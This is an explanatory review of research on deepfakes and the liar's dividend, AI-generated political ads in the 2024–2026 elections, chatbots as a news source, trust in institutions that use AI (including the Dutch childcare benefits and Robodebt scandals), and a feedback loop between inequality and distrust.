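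A deepfake is a realistic image, sound recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI, usually to show a real person doing or saying something that never happened. Researchers disagree about whether a deepfake has to deceive anyone, according to *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025), a review of definitions. Some would count a comedy sketch with a computer-generated president, for example. People can also mislead viewers without AI by slowing a clip down, cutting out a sentence or giving a real video a false caption. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler say in *Beyond Credibility* that these simpler methods are more common than deepfakes.

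Fakes can do harm by leading people to believe something false, such as the forged recording of a judge taking a bribe, or to doubt something true. If the recording is genuine but the judge persuades people that it is fake, trust in the court may hold up, but a corrupt judge keeps her job and the court is less trustworthy. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that wrongdoers like this judge get when the existence of fakes makes it easier to deny genuine evidence.

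Doubt about evidence can be dangerous even when nobody is hiding a crime. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, mention a video that showed Gabon's president in good health. An allegation that the video was a deepfake helped to set off a failed military coup.

In a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. Some of the Americans watched a forged speech in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol.

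### Why denying a genuine recording can pay

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows when a false denial is worth making. Suppose that viewers can't tell fake recordings from genuine ones. Damaging recordings of innocent politicians are all fake, and these politicians always deny them. Guilty politicians deny genuine recordings half the time. The table applies these assumptions to 1,000 damaging recordings.

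| | 1 in 100 is fake | 30 in 100 are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings that politicians deny | 495 | 350 |
| Fake recordings that politicians deny | 10 | 300 |
| Chance that a denied recording is genuine | 98% | 54% |

If a politician stays silent about an incriminating recording, viewers conclude that it is real, because an innocent politician would have denied it. When fakes are rare, a denial lowers viewers' estimate of the chance that she is guilty only from 100% to 98%, so a guilty politician gains little by denying it. When 30 in 100 recordings are fake, a denial lowers the estimate to 54%.

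The assumption that viewers can't spot fakes is plausible. In a study at Utah Valley University, people found deepfakes at least as credible as real videos, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. Viewers don't know the true share of fakes, so the result depends on how common they think fakes are. If they believe that 30 in 100 recordings are fake when only 1 is, the guilty politician still gets the larger benefit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a similar calculation and defines the liar's dividend as the chance viewers give to a genuine recording being fake. In the table, that chance is 2% in one case and 46% in the other.

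The dividend shrinks as more guilty politicians deny real recordings. If all of them did, viewers would learn nothing from a denial, and the 54% would rise to 70%. False denials also harm innocent politicians. When a forger frames a politician and she truthfully denies it, viewers in the second column still think the recording is 54% likely to be real.

Good detectors would shrink the liar's dividend. If a detector caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine recordings, viewers could be about 92% sure that a denied recording was genuine if it passed the check. If the detector caught only 20% of fakes, they could be about 58% sure. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots as detectors in 2026. Most could not identify AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had created the material themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making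 Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

Cameras could instead attach a digital signature that forgers can't copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that once most genuine recordings have one, the dividend disappears for signed recordings but grows for unsigned ones. If 600 of the 700 genuine recordings in the second column were signed, 100 genuine recordings and 300 fakes would remain unsigned, and an unsigned recording that someone denied would be only 14% likely to be genuine. A witness who filmed a police beating on an old phone that can't sign recordings would be much easier to discredit.

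Denying that genuine evidence is real can be useful even if nobody believes the denial. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses trials at the International Criminal Court, where a commander shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order might say that someone had cloned his voice. If the judges have to call experts to examine the file, he gains time whatever the experts conclude.

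### Experiments with false denials

Schiff and colleagues ran five preregistered experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

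After written reports, denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when they stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when they blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Blaming opponents also won over some supporters of the other party. However, a fact-check could cancel the gain in support.

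When participants had seen a video, the denials failed in three of four tests. In the other test, in November 2022, blaming opponents produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. Most participants apparently thought at the time that fake videos were rare, which is the situation in the first column of the table.

The gains in support after written reports may have had little to do with deepfakes. Calling a story misinformation worked at least as well as denying it, and politicians could deny stories long before AI. If the two responses work about equally well, most of the benefit comes from denial itself. The gains also did not clearly depend on people believing the politician. In the last experiment, which used a clearer question, belief in the scandal fell from 44% to about 35%. In the earlier experiments, belief hardly changed, but support still rose. Some participants may have liked that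 the politician fought back.

Video may now offer less protection against false denials. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) questioned 182 people in Germany, most of them students, in early 2024. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and imagined seeing it online with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the leadership ability of politicians who lied at 4.4 and 4.1, and of those who apologised at about 3.0. They were also more inclined to think the video was fake if the politician had said so.

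Comparing a lie with an apology makes the liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake, look larger than it is. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so part of the gap comes from the damage done by confessing, which would exist without deepfakes. The researchers estimate that only about 0.2 of the 1.2-point gap came from people thinking that the video was fake.

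False claims that genuine evidence is AI-generated can fail. The Sudanese politician Ardol said that AI had generated a recording that investigations proved to be authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) finds that most people rejected his claim because the speakers used inside jokes and local slang, which people thought AI could not imitate. However, people were more uncertain about this claim than about an actual deepfake in the same study. Jokes and slang may also stop persuading people that a recording is genuine, since AI has become better at both.

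Politicians in stable democracies also use the tactic. In September 2025, Donald Trump said a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated after his own team had indicated it was real, according to an AP headline cited in *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video. Doubt can also make people prove obvious facts. During the war in Iran in March 2026, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a "proof of life" video, according to a New York Times headline listed in the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*.

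### Why a newspaper can gain from doubt

False denials did not lower trust in the media in either set of experiments, but directly showing people how good fakes have become did lower it slightly. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper that employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes, assigned at random. One group looked at three pairs of pictures, had to say which ones AI had generated, and got 28% of the answers right. The other group had to say where real pictures had been taken and got 88% right.

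The AI quiz increased people's worry about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in each of the six outlets and platforms in the survey, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, the public broadcasters and TikTok, by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations. These drops in trust are tiny. For example, trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by about 0.02 points from 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

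Yet those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more often than the other group over the next three days, and about 1.5% more often over two weeks. Five months later, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.1). That difference amounts to fewer than 40 people among the roughly 6,200 whom the researchers could track.

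Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information. Fakes make every source less reliable, but they affect a careful newspaper less. If, for example, fakes raise the share of stories a newspaper gets wrong from 5% to 8%, and the share a social media feed gets wrong from 20% to 40%, a reader has good reason to trust both less. She also has more reason to read the newspaper, because its advantage has grown from 15 percentage points to 32.

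The benefit may be limited to newspapers that people already trust. Participants gave Süddeutsche Zeitung almost the highest possible rating, so few of them can have been hostile to the press. The quiz had no effect on visits among light readers. The worry had also worn off by February 2026, when a survey of 1,683 people found no remaining difference in concern between the groups. A newspaper can offer readers a reliable alternative to fakes only if it can still pay reporters, and AI summaries in search results may make that harder.

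### AI content in the elections of 2024 to 2026

Many people expected fakes to do the most damage in elections. PolitiFact reported that sixteen American states passed laws on AI in campaigns before the 2024 vote, but afterwards it called that vote "not the AI election". The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content in that year's European elections. VICE reported that these mostly reached people who already agreed with them.

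AI video has improved a great deal since then, and campaigns use it far more. The references in *CivicBench* include an October 2025 report by the broadcaster RTÉ on deepfakes aimed at Ireland's presidential election. In the United States, researchers had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026, up from 33 in May, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In October the count was 220 ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

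Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending on these ads reached $187 million over the whole midterm campaign, and that 90% of them came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The researchers find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they miss some. They probably missed some in 2024 too, which means the growth since then may be less extreme than it looks.

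One group showed a lifelike deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, saying "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist", according to PolitiFact. Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and that he won. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) also concludes that AI ads did not seem to sway the midterms as a whole.

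A candidate's victory is weak evidence that fakes had no effect. If they cut her winning margin from six points to four, she still wins. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads. The election results do show that heavy use of fakes doesn't always decide a race.

*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that before the vote, experts worried that voters would fall for fakes and also start to doubt what was real. Afterwards, experts told CNA that the real harm might be an erosion of trust. The research foundation of a trade association for political consultants found some support for this when it added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos. Voters were significantly more distrustful of the videos with disclaimers, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.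 If disclaimers also lower trust in genuine footage, laws that require them could increase doubt about real evidence even if they protect voters from fakes.

### Demand, attention and cheaper supply

The apparently small effects in elections fit an older argument that demand and attention limit the spread of false information more than supply does. A person who reads 50 posts a day will still read about 50 if AI adds a million more. People who want to read that an election was stolen could already find more such stories than they had time to read, and others scroll past them. *Echoes of Doubt* cites research showing that internet users see misinformation less often than many people assume. Schiff and colleagues describe the related view that a single fake story rarely persuades anyone, because it is a small part of what people read.

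This is a good argument against the fear that fakes will change what millions of people believe, but it is much weaker against the liar's dividend, which depends on how common people think fakes are. *Echoes of Doubt* notes that public concern about misinformation is relatively high even though exposure is low. Warnings about deepfakes could therefore help guilty politicians dismiss genuine evidence even if hardly anyone saw a deepfake.

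AI may also change demand, because it makes personalised messages cheap to produce. A campaign that used to write one ad for a whole state can now write one for retired nurses who worry about hospital closures, and they are more likely to read it. Javaid (2026) predicts in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered in 2026 will help campaigns aim ads at such narrow groups.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that dozens of studies have found that AI-written messages and conversations with AI can change people's minds. But participants in those studies usually had to read the message, whereas voters can ignore it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom how they would feel about a campaign contacting them. People judged contact from a chatbot more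 harshly than contact from a human campaigner on five of six measures, including how acceptable it was and how much they trusted the organisation behind it. The result for the sixth measure, willingness to take part, was less clear. A campaign could avoid this harsher judgement by hiding its use of AI, as long as nobody found out.

Groups of fake accounts could also influence people by making an opinion look common, because people often judge what is reasonable by what others seem to think. Mentxaka and colleagues cite a paper that calls "malicious AI swarms" an emerging threat. If 20 residents post regularly in a town's online group, 30 fake residents who agree with one another would be the majority. A reader might then change her mind about local opinion, though no single post would have persuaded her. This is an argument about what such groups could do, and researchers have not yet shown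 how often it works.

Fakes that get into ordinary newspapers can also reach people who would never look for them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fake stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed quotes a researcher who said that legitimate outlets published some of this material. Readers who learned of this would have good reason to trust those outlets less.

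### Chatbots as a source of news

Chatbots might bring political information, true or false, to people who avoid the news. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* argues that people with little interest in politics or little trust in the media could start asking chatbots about politics, since the tools are easy to use and already built into search engines and messaging apps. It also mentions that people who already follow the news might instead benefit most.

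So far, few people seem to rely on chatbots for election news. In Pew Research Center figures cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), 8% of American adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler found that between 5% and 18% of the questions in his collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most were about facts, such as the date of an election, and far fewer were about whom to vote for.

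Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots and AI summaries were accurate 92% to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. They did worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If 80 of every 1,000 adults each asked one such question, 4 to 6 would get a wrong answer. The Brennan Center also found that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, so some users may end up with fewer false beliefs.

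A voter can use a chatbot without trusting it more than an election office. Election officials set the time the polls close, so a voter who gets the correct time from ChatGPT has relied on the office without noticing. If the answer is wrong and she misses the vote, she may blame the office, even though it had no control over the answer. Lia Merivaki of Washington State University presented survey data showing that election officials worry most about the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public trust.

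To show that trust is moving from institutions to chatbots, researchers would have to ask the same people about both over several years. A single survey could mislead, because people who already distrust newspapers may be the first to turn to chatbots. Chatbot users would then trust newspapers less than other people do, even if chatbots had changed nobody's opinion. The figures on use and accuracy can't show whether trust has moved. The German experiment suggests movement in the opposite direction, since readers who learned how convincing fakes are went back to a newspaper they knew, but it did not offer them a chatbot as an alternative.

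## Trust in institutions that rely on AI

Courts, government agencies, universities and newsrooms now use AI in their own work. If that AI makes mistakes, they could lose trust even in a country with no deepfakes and no job losses. An election office, for example, has no control over what ChatGPT tells voters, but it will deserve the blame if AI it installed strikes eligible voters off the register. Institutions could also gain trust if AI helped them work faster and make fewer mistakes.

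### What AI might do to expertise, decisions and relationships

Hartzog and Silbey argue that the damage comes from the basic design of the technology. Their article, since published in the UC Law Journal, defines an institution as a set of shared norms and roles in a field such as law or medicine. Organisations such as courts and hospitals put those norms into practice. On this view, a court produces verdicts, but its judges also give reasons, its junior staff learn from senior ones, and people who lose a case may accept the result because they accept the procedure.

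Their case rests on three premises, one of which is that AI erodes expertise. Staff who hand over tasks that need judgement may lose their skills or never acquire them, as some workers who depend on AI do. Hartzog and Silbey's idea of expertise also includes the way an organisation's members train, check and defer to one another. A hospital could keep all its doctors and still lose much of this shared expertise if they consulted a machine instead of each other.

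Another premise is that AI bypasses the reflection and conflict that go into decisions, and hands machines some moral choices that people ought to make. When an agency refuses someone a benefit, for example, the file may pass through several people, any of whom can object. If the decision is automated and nobody objects any more, the agency has fewer chances to notice that a rule has stopped making sense.

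The remaining premise is that AI isolates people. A student who takes every question to a chatbot gets less practice at arguing with classmates or putting up with a difficult teacher. The argument is that if enough people lose that practice, they will stop caring about the common purpose that holds a university or a newspaper together.

Hartzog and Silbey conclude that AI harms institutions even when people use it well. They admit that many institutions were already "fragile and ineffective", and say that removing AI would not necessarily repair them. They discuss a more hopeful proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, under which public bodies would use AI only if people remained accountable, staff could check the system, and using it did not weaken the body's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that such safeguards would survive in offices where everyone is under pressure to save time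 and money.

### Perlman's reply

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that the claim that AI destroys institutions seems to implicitly compare AI's effects with institutions as they ought to be, according to the abstract of his reply in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* Real courts are slow and expensive. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may do better with a chatbot that makes some mistakes than with no help, but a tenant who gives up a competent lawyer for the chatbot may do worse. Whether AI helps tenants overall depends on how many are in each position.

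Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, mentions two reasons to read Perlman with some care. Suffolk is enthusiastic about AI, and Perlman discloses that Claude helped him draft the reply. Neither makes his argument wrong, and the question about the comparison is a good one.

Horwitz sees a disagreement about method between Perlman, who wants to weigh the harms and benefits of particular uses, and Hartzog and Silbey, who treat the danger as so severe and irreversible that it calls for precaution. Which approach is better depends partly on how dependent institutions become on AI. Trial and error is sensible if a university can try AI marking for five years, find that it was a mistake and go back, but going back will be hard if by then it has no staff who can mark an essay.

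Horwitz himself questions whether AI is the original cause, because commitment to institutional roles was weakening before generative AI. His example is the New York Times in 2020, when reporters protested against a decision by the separate opinion section and that section's editor lost his job. He suggests that AI may be "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". This fits the long fall in political trust, which began decades before ChatGPT, but it is harder to test than a claim that AI started the decline.

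### Which of these claims could be tested

Researchers could find out whether AI erodes expertise by applying the withdrawal test to a whole office. The existing trials, with endoscopists and puzzle-solvers, measured individuals over short periods and had mixed results. They don't show what happens to an office where nobody has trained a newcomer for ten years.

The premise about decisions is partly a factual claim and partly a value judgement. Researchers could count how often officials overrule the AI, how long they spend on each file and how often appeals succeed. But these measurements cannot establish that a person, rather than an AI, ought to make a particular moral choice. Someone could believe that only a human being may send another to prison, even if software made fewer mistakes.

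The claim about isolation is empirical and could prove true or false, though Horwitz calls it "probably most indisputable". A lecturer who no longer marks 200 essays might spend the time talking to students, or the university might give her 200 more students. Surveys of the same departments before and after they adopt AI could show which happens.

The "death sentence" claim can't be tested as it stands because it has no date. Hartzog and Silbey also say that AI gives an institution a half-life, but they don't say how long it is, so a court that still works well in 2040 would not contradict them. Their definition of AI covers facial recognition and automated decisions as well as chatbots, whereas Perlman's reply is mainly about generative AI. The best-documented public scandals involve automated decisions, which a defence of chatbots doesn't address.

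### Delegation as a principal–agent problem

Political scientists use the relationship between a principal and an agent to describe more precisely what can go wrong when a government hands work to AI. A principal gives a task to an agent, as a homeowner does when she hires a builder to repair her roof. The builder knows more about roofs than she does and may want to finish early, so she protects herself by inspecting the work, keeping the option of hiring someone else, and going to court if the roof leaks.

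Researchers who tested this theory in a British survey experiment identify a tension in AI for each of these protections: whether anyone can understand how the system reached a decision (assessability), whether the government can take the work back (dependency), and whether the person affected can challenge the result (contestability). They also describe a danger they call "failure by success", in which a system works well at first, so the government hands over more work and lets more staff go, and the problems appear only once the change is hard to reverse.

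How easily people can contest decisions can matter more than how accurate the decisions are. Suppose officials decide 100,000 cases a year and get 4% wrong. If half of those 4,000 people appeal successfully, 2,000 wrong decisions stand. Software then replaces the officials and gets only 3% wrong, but appeals become so difficult that only a tenth of the 3,000 people affected succeed, so 2,700 wrong decisions stand. An audit of first decisions would show an improvement, even though 700 more people a year would be left with a wrong decision.

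Government rarely involves just one principal and one agent. *New development* (2026), an article on AI agents in public administration, describes three relationships in which control can weaken: between officials and the AI they use, between senior officials and junior ones who work with AI, and between a government and the company that builds the system. If a benefit claim goes wrong, each party can blame another. Software also does not fear losing its reputation as a person does, so penalties work only if they reach a person or a company.

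In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, Sandri and Novelli use the same theory and report a shared conclusion in the research that AI amplifies democracy's existing problems rather than introducing entirely new ones. Citizens have never been able to inspect everything officials do in their name, and AI would add another agent that even the officials may be unable to question.

### A British experiment with imagined government offices

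The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through the survey platform Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and party, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of how the country supposedly handled tax returns, welfare applications and bail (the release of defendants before trial), each in one of five randomly chosen versions. In one version, people did the work. In another, AI did it and brought benefits such as quicker refunds. The other three described the same benefits, but each added a long warning about one of the tensions.

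After each description, participants rated on scales from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how much they felt that control over important decisions was slipping away. The table shows the estimated averages.

| What participants read | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits, but the state depends on the AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
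| Benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but nobody understands the decisions | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Stressing the benefits raised trust by half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations, which would move the average person to about the 64th percentile. It also made people feel less in control, even though they had read only good things about the system. Compared with the version in which people did the work, the warnings lowered trust by about as much as the benefits raised it. Their effect on the sense of control was more than twice as large. Of those given the version in which people did the work, 45.4% scored above the middle of that scale, compared with 81.6% of those who read about dependence.

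The paper also gives 45.4% as the share of people in the group without AI who wanted the government to use more of it. The repetition may be a copying error or a coincidence. The paper's statistical models imply that about 44% of that group wanted more AI, so the figure is plausible there. An average score of 4.14 on lost control would also fit with a little under half of people scoring above 4. It is worth checking either percentage against the latest version of the paper before relying on it.

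Trust rose most for welfare, by 0.67 points, compared with 0.41 for tax and 0.38 for bail. The warnings about dependence and appeals had weaker effects on trust in the welfare case, and these were not statistically significant. This may be because participants read that officials took four to six weeks to process an ordinary welfare claim, while AI could approve a simple one within a day. A family that can't pay its rent might accept some loss of control to get a faster decision.

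That comparison also makes the benefits hard to interpret. The version without AI stressed tedious work, delays and human error, while the version with AI described a fast and consistent service. Some of the gain in trust may therefore come from better service, and hiring more tax officials might have raised trust too. No group read about fast human officials, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better service from the effect of using AI.

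The researchers also wrote the warnings to be alarming. People in the dependence group read that the tax office had laid off its experts, that the system had made systematic mistakes, and that nobody was left who could find the cause. A sensible person would trust such a government less, because in the story these failures had already happened. The experiment is good evidence of how people react when they learn of such failures, but it can't show how often they occur or how many citizens would hear about them.

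As in the experiments on job losses, participants may have been judging the imagined government and not the real one. The benefits alone raised trust by half a point, while the benefits with a warning lowered it by about half a point. If these effects did carry over to real governments, a rough calculation suggests that average trust would fall once more than about half the population had heard of a serious problem.

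### Two scandals before generative AI

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications staff should check, and a foreign nationality could raise a family's score. Staff did not know why the model had picked a file. The harshest treatment came from rules that people applied. Officials often demanded back the whole benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros, when parents had made a small mistake or failed to pay a small part of the cost themselves. Many families fell into debt. Until 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld this approach.

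In Australia, software replaced more of the human work. The welfare agency pays people according to what they earn each fortnight. From 2015, in the scheme later known as Robodebt, it looked for overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year and then truthfully claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her average is $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 in every fortnight of her claim. The agency would demand money back unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old.

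| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Chose which claims staff checked | Calculated debts |
| Who was harmed | Tens of thousands of parents | More than 400,000 benefit recipients |
| An early official warning | Ombudsman's report, 2017 | Government lawyers' advice, 2014 |
| When the government gave way | Cabinet resigned, January 2021 | Conceded in court, November 2019 |
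| Putting it right | Still handling claims in 2025 | Refunds from 2020, more compensation agreed in 2025 |

Both scandals fit the principal–agent account only in part. Dutch officials could not assess the risk scores, and Australians found their debts very hard to contest. But neither government had lost the ability to do the work by hand. Australian ministers had already counted the expected savings in the budget, so they had come to rely on the money rather than the software. Robodebt's averaging was also simple arithmetic that anyone could check. The royal commission that investigated the scheme blamed ministers and officials for ignoring legal advice, which better software would not have prevented.

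The scandals also do not show how much such failures reduce trust. The official inquiries examined what had happened and whether it was lawful, but did not measure public confidence. Dutch surveys recorded falling trust in the government in 2021, but trust had jumped at the start of the pandemic, so some of the fall was probably a return to normal. As with job losses, a loss of trust only among the people directly harmed would barely show in a national survey. Robodebt's victims were about 2% of Australian adults, and if the trust of each had dropped by 3 points out of 10, the national average would have fallen by about 0.06 points.

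### Newer failures, with generative AI

Generative AI has produced a different kind of failure. In 2025 the Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises unemployed people who do not meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgement about Robodebt. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and returned part of the fee. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed.

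Courts have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 two American federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including made-up quotations. They later told a senator that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools, and that the drafts were issued before the usual review. This is a small example of the short-circuited decision that Hartzog and Silbey describe. The older safeguards still worked, because the lawyers in the cases complained and the judges replaced the rulings within weeks.

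Nobody seems to have lost a benefit or gone to prison because of these errors, and correcting them took weeks or months instead of years. But experts were reading these documents closely, and a person who receives a standard letter about a tax refund may have no lawyer to spot an invented rule.

People can suspect officials of using AI without proof. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes many of the tariff figures that the Trump administration announced in April 2025 as bizarre. Commentators noticed that popular chatbots suggested a formula similar to the administration's, but nobody showed that officials had got it from one. If people start to assume that any strange decision came from a chatbot, an agency could lose respect even if it hadn't used AI.

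### When AI might raise trust

A faster and more accurate service could raise trust, as the British experiment suggests, though this seems to depend a good deal on how the AI is used and who uses it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities, for instance in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical where it replaces judgement or threatens their rights. People can also base their trust in an AI system on their trust in the institution using it, so they might welcome a new system in a popular health service but be suspicious of the same one in an unpopular tax office.

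Only 21 of those studies were about public administration, and nearly 60% of all the studies relied on surveys. Surveys are better evidence of what people say about AI in general than of how they feel after a year of dealing with it. To study the effect of that experience, a government could introduce an AI system in some offices, chosen at random, and compare trust and outcomes among the people served by offices with and without it. It would have to tell people that AI was involved, since otherwise they might think that the staff had improved.

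Making a service fairer won't please everyone either. If strict judges grant bail to 30% of a certain kind of defendant and lenient judges to 70%, a risk score that brings them all to 50% means that similar defendants are treated alike. But some defendants whom a lenient judge would have released are now in jail and know they lost out, while those who gained may never realise it.

People can also distrust AI because they suspect the motives of whoever runs it. The usual theory is that people trust a government's technology if it is useful and easy to use. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) argues that this theory assumes they already trust the government. It suggests that above some level of AI use, trust may depend instead on whether people see competing interests behind the decisions. If a research agency used AI to score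 grant applications, a rejected biologist might suspect that the government had told it to mark down studies of climate change. She would have no official to ask, and high average accuracy would not reassure her. This is an argument about what could happen, and no one has measured the level at which trust would change in this way.

### Penalties for AI in politics

Some evidence from 2026 on political campaigning suggests that people think less of organisations that openly use AI. In experiments by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, the prospect of contact from a chatbot instead of a human campaigner lowered people's ratings of the organisation behind it by 0.55 points on a 7-point scale in the United States and 0.48 in the United Kingdom. Openly trying to change people's minds lowered ratings by less, about 0.4 points in both countries. The drop in ratings caused by the chatbot was no larger when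 the organisation also openly tried to change people's minds, and in the United Kingdom it was smaller.

Participants had named an issue they cared about and then read that the campaign disagreed with them, so they had reason to be irritable. But they were no less willing to talk to a chatbot than to a person. People can apparently think a practice is wrong and still take part in it.

People may also disapprove of how an organisation uses AI without turning against the organisation. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans, who were especially critical of parties that used AI to deceive voters. But the parties lost no significant support, even among independents and opponents. Support instead rose for stricter regulation, including a complete ban on developing AI.

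The two sets of results may differ because one concerned an unnamed organisation and the other concerned political parties, about which most Americans had already made up their minds. Government agencies might be somewhere in between. Few people have strong loyalties to a tax office, so it would be more vulnerable than a party to a loss of trust, but they can't switch to a competitor. Some of their resentment might instead lead to complaints, appeals or votes for tighter rules, which a question about trust wouldn't measure. Most of this evidence, including the British experiment, comes from a small group of researchers who use similar methods and describe AI to people in a few sentences. It would be more convincing if others found the same with services that people actually use.

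## Whether inequality and distrust reinforce each other

If AI concentrates wealth and people trust their governments less as a result, inequality could then grow further. Bell and Korinek describe a loop in which inequality weakens democracies, which then do less to redistribute income. They expect inequality to weaken democracy through the influence of rich people, corruption, populism and public discontent. They think an economic shock, such as AI displacing many workers at once, could speed up the loop until society settles into a new state with much larger income gaps and less of a voice for ordinary citizens.

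Inequality can rise while trust in government stays the same, for example if rich people get their taxes cut through quiet lobbying. Distrust can also reduce inequality if angry voters elect a government that taxes the rich more heavily. And politicians sometimes create distrust on purpose. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article from the American teachers' union AFT, describes elected leaders who dismantle democracy, partly by undermining public confidence in elections.

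### How strong the loop has to be

Suppose that one extra unit of inequality lowers trust by x units, and each unit of lost trust raises inequality by y units. A shock that raises inequality by 1 then lowers trust by x, which raises inequality by another xy. That increase lowers trust again, which adds a further xy × xy, and so on. If xy is less than 1, the additions shrink and the total is

final rise in inequality = first rise × 1/(1 − xy)

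| x | y | xy | Final rise after a first rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No limit |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.83 |

"Vicious circle" can therefore describe very different situations. With x at 0.5 and y at 0.4, the loop adds a quarter to the original shock and then dies out. The effect grows without limit only if xy is 1 or more. In the last row, voters respond to distrust by choosing more redistribution, so the loop offsets part of the shock. The choice of units doesn't change xy, because measuring trust from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 makes x ten times larger and y ten times smaller.

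No study has estimated both numbers for AI. The experiments in which people read about job losses give a hint about x, but they recorded what people said about an imagined future. To estimate y, researchers would have to measure how taxes and benefits change when trust falls for a reason unrelated to the economy, in many countries and over many years.

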